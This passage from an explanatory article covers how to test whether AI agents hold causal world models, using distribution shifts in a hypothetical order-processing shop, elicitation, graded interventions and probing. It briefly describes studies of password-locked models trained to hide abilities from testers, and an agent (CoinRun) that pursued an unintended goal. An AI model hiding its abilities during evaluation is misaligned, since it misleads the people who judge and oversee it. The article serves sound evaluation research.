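| The "new" case was in the training data | The agent has read about shops where the same thing happened | Build two environments with the same ordinary logs but opposite correct answers |
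| The regularity still held | The website looks different, but paid orders still leave on time | Run a simple policy that uses only the regularity; if it passes too, the test is uninformative |
| The agent relearned during the test | After three complaints, it stops trusting payments | Freeze the weights, clear the memory between orders, withhold the results and score the first decision |

One way to check whether an agent has memorised the answer is to test it in two environments that require opposite answers, because a memorised answer can be right in only one of them. Another is to search the training data for the test case, but outsiders rarely have access to the data, and a search for exact matches would miss close variants.

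If relearning counts as a pass, testers should still report the first decision and the later improvement separately.

### Does a failure show that the model is missing?

*Elicitation* means getting a model to use an ability it already has. The ICML 2025 position paper *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that a bad score alone doesn't show that a network lacks a robust world model. Anyone who claims that it does lack one must either examine the network's internals or argue that the test fully elicited what the network can do. The paper cites transformers trained on Othello, where studies of the internals suggest a more robust world model than behavioural tests do. It proposes a protocol that combines evaluation with elicitation.

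*The Elicitation Game* supports the worry about incomplete elicitation. It uses models that researchers trained to hide an ability, so the tester knows the ability is there. A password-locked model, for example, performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. The paper also introduces a kind that is harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds, while steering, which alters a network's activations, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the harder kind. A tester who had tried only prompting and steering would have wrongly concluded that this model couldn't write the code.

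These models were trained to hide their abilities, so the results don't show how often ordinary agents have unused causal knowledge. Fine-tuning can also teach the missing knowledge instead of revealing it. The tester can check for this by giving the same fine-tuning to a copy that never had the relevant training. If that copy also passes, the fine-tuning probably taught the knowledge.

The main reply to the position paper is that a world model doesn't protect a deployed agent whose behaviour never depends on it. The customer gets the same false reassurance whether the agent has no model of what releases parcels or has a correct one and doesn't use it. Vafa and colleagues make the related point that a network's internal mechanisms may not reflect how it behaves on new data.

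Both sides are right, but about different questions. The position paper is about predicting what future systems will be capable of, so an unused ability matters because a better prompt might soon bring it out. A shop deciding whether to deploy an agent today should test it with the prompt and tools it will have in use. If the agent fails that test, the shop has a good reason not to deploy it, whatever caused the failure.

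The position paper's standard is also hard to meet. There is always another prompt to try, so nobody can prove full elicitation by listing failed attempts. Looking inside the network doesn't settle the question either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may have learned spurious correlations that analyzing the geometry of its representations doesn't reveal. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activity into readable features, often fail on out-of-distribution data and frequently return null results. A more modest claim, such as "the agent still failed after fine-tuning on 100 related decisions", is easier to defend.

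### A test for the order-processing agent

Engineers build two test shops:

- In the **payment shop**, marking an order as paid makes the warehouse release the parcel a minute later.
- In the **check shop**, a fraud check marks the order as paid when it passes, and releases the parcel a minute later. The log doesn't record the check.

The ordinary logs of the two shops look the same, so no agent could learn from them which shop it is in. The engineers add 20 trials to each log, in which a clerk marks an order as paid early. These parcels leave a minute after being marked in the payment shop, but in the check shop they wait for the check, which usually takes a day. A separate copy of the agent learns from each shop's log.

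In the test, a customer asks about a paid order, and the agent must either confirm that the parcel will leave within the hour or alert the warehouse. The engineers first make sure that both copies handle ordinary orders correctly, then freeze the weights and add three conditions:

1. **Intervention.** An import from an old database marks waiting orders as paid, and the payment source reads "import", a word that was never in the log. The agent should confirm in the payment shop and alert the warehouse in the check shop. It has a chance to notice the change, because hundreds of orders become "paid" in the same second.
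2. **Matched surface change.** The usual process marks the order as paid, but the source reads "portal", which is just as unfamiliar. The agent should confirm in both shops.
3. **Intervention with a notice.** The agent learns that an import, rather than the usual process, marked the order as paid. The notice doesn't mention what will happen to the parcel.

The import differs from the clerk's entries, so remembering what happened to "clerk" orders isn't enough. These are the most useful patterns of results:

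| Surface change, both shops | Import, payment shop | Import, check shop | Import with notice, check shop | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The agent's decisions fit the causal structure of each shop |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right | It can use the right structure but doesn't notice the change |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | It treats payment as the cause in both shops, plans badly, or needs more elicitation |
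| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | It distrusts imports, whatever the shop |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | It alerts the warehouse to anything unfamiliar |

An engineer who tested only the import in the check shop would see the same success in the first, fourth and fifth rows. The notice could also make a cautious agent raise the alarm, so the agent should also receive the notice in the payment shop, where the right response is still to confirm.

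The third row needs a follow-up. If the agent predicts that the parcel will stay but confirms anyway, it has a planning problem. If it predicts that the parcel will leave, the engineers can point it to the clerk's trials, then fine-tune it on other decisions. They should give the same fine-tuning to a copy that never saw the trials.

If the agent has an explicit world model, the engineers can also test it directly. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) starts the real environment and the model from the same saved state, applies the same actions to both and compares the results. In the shop, this would show whether the model wrongly predicts the result of an import, regardless of how the agent plans.

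### Graded interventions

The engineers can also vary the strength of the intervention. Suppose they hide the payment source and tell the agent that the import marked a share p of the orders as paid, while the usual process marked the rest. In the check shop, the chance that a parcel leaves within the hour is about 1 − p. If both mistakes are equally bad, the agent should confirm when p is below 0.5 and alert the warehouse when it is above. An agent that treats payment as the cause confirms at every p, while one that alerts the warehouse to anything unusual sends an alert even at p = 0.1. As in the theorem about shifts, the value of p at which an agent switches measures the probability implied by its decisions.

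Relative scores can be misleading in graded tests. Ghosh ran frozen predictors in altered rooms and divided each one's error there by its error in its training room. In three rearranged layouts, the median ratio rose from 1.9 to 5.3 as the share of random actions in the training data rose from 1% to 99%. Ghosh concludes that varied actions widen experience only within the familiar layout. But the ratio can also rise because the error in the familiar layout fell. For example, an error that increases from 0.010 to 0.019 gives a ratio of 1.9, while an error that increases from 0.002 to 0.0106 gives a ratio of 5.3, even though the final error is smaller. Testers should therefore report the errors as well as the ratios.

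### How many interventions are enough?

The number of interventions a test needs depends on how many hypotheses are still plausible. In the shop, release might require both a payment and a passed check. The import alone can't distinguish this from the check shop, because the parcel stays in both. The engineers need a second intervention that blocks the payment record after the check has passed, so that the parcel leaves only in the check shop. With yes-or-no outcomes and no randomness, m interventions can separate at most 2ᵐ hypotheses, so separating three hypotheses takes at least two interventions.

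Each intervention also needs enough varied cases. An agent that guesses has a 25% chance of getting two orders right. If developers try 20 versions of such an agent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one gets both right. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that an extensive search for good settings may select an image classifier that got the only two counterexamples right by chance. On one dataset, the setting that did best on the images used for selection was not the one that did best in the final test.

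With 20 orders, a guessing agent has only a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. The best of 20 guessing versions has a 34% chance, so developers need to test the version they choose on a fresh set of orders. The orders must also differ in more than their numbers. If an agent always answers the same question the same way, 20 near-identical orders provide little more evidence than one.

Song and Cai's formula for finding causal links shows the value of deliberate intervention. If there is one link to find and the system detects half of the responses, 6 trials are enough for a 95% chance of finding it when every trial includes the relevant action. If only one trial in ten includes that action, the formula requires 60.

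However, their rule accepts a link after a single positive trial. In the check shop, suppose 10% of waiting parcels would leave within the hour anyway. After 20 early entries by the clerk, the chance that at least one parcel leaves is 88%, and that would count as evidence that payment releases parcels. The engineers can avoid this mistake by comparing these orders with similar ones that the clerk left alone.

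### Why an average score isn't enough

Suppose the test in the check shop has 80 ordinary orders, 10 with the "portal" label, and 10 from the import. An agent that treats payment as the cause gets the import orders wrong and scores 90%. An agent that alerts the warehouse to anything unfamiliar gets the "portal" orders wrong and also scores 90%. The average drop is the same, but only the first agent would tell customers that parcels were leaving when they weren't.

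The same problem occurs in published benchmarks. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too, which many researchers take as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can result from averaging over very different examples. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models for diagnosing chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was high. The researchers searched for groups where the models did badly, so a random group of patients wouldn't show as large an effect.

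A change of conditions can also make a test easier. When Ghosh opened the blue door and closed the red one, the models' errors generally stayed close to those in the training layout, and the best graph-based model's error fell to 16% of its earlier value. This layout was easier to predict than the original because the closed red door confined the agents. A steady score under a shift may therefore mean only that the shift was easy. In another comparison, the combined error score did not show that adding a memory reduced the error in predicted velocities by a factor of 10 to 1,000 where the agents moved slowly, but not where they moved fast.

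A world model can predict an agent's success rate correctly and still be wrong about how the agent fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares robot policies' runs in simulations generated by world models with reference runs. Some world models predicted the policies' success rates fairly well but misrepresented which failures occurred or when. The simulations also often understated how much a change to the scene affected success. The benchmark's failure labels describe only visible behaviour, so they don't identify the cause inside the policy.

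*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends that benchmarks report types of failure, the worst results and the conditions under which performance breaks down. For the shop, reporting a separate score for each condition would be enough to prevent the worst misreadings.

### Shift compared with other tests

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) sorts the tests that go by the name "world-model evaluation" into eight levels, because they often measure different things. The main alternatives to a distribution shift also answer different questions:

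| Test | What the tester needs | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A change that requires different behaviour | What the agent does after this change | Why it does so, and what it would do after other changes |
| Probing | Access to the activations and the true states | Which information the network contains | Whether the agent uses the information |
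| Extraction from the policy | An agent that can pursue many different goals | What its choices imply about the effects of its actions | Whether it plans with this information |
| Fine-tuning on new tasks | Permission to retrain copies of the agent | Whether earlier learning carries over | How the original agent would behave |

A probe might find the status of the fraud check in the shop agent's activations. But Vafa and colleagues note that several different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and an ordinary probe can't show which one the network uses. Editing the activations gives better evidence of this.

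Planning uses a world model and a goal to derive a policy. Richens and colleagues describe extraction, which uses the policy and the goal to derive the world model, so the tester has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. For example, the CoinRun agent's designers wanted it to get the coin, but it ran to the end of the level. A tester who assumed it was trying to reach the coin would draw false conclusions about its beliefs.

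In the shop, extraction would be useful if the agent could mark orders as paid, because its choices between goals would then reveal what it expects to happen. If only clerks and imports can do so, extraction can't directly measure the agent's expectations about payments, because it recovers the effects of the agent's own actions. Hidden states also limit extraction. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the method to agents that choose partly at random, but points out that if all states look the same to an agent, nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its policy.

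Fine-tuning on new tasks shows whether an agent can reuse what it has learned. Vafa and colleagues report that models that scored higher on their inductive bias probe also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same world model. However, a shop agent could learn a new task quickly and still rely on an imported payment.

A shift test is the most direct of the four methods for deployment decisions because it observes the agent's behaviour under the change in question. The other methods are more useful for finding out why the agent failed, or for estimating how it might respond to untested changes. Someone still has to judge which changes are likely, and Ghosh notes that users can't learn from a model alone which kind of change a new deployment will involve.
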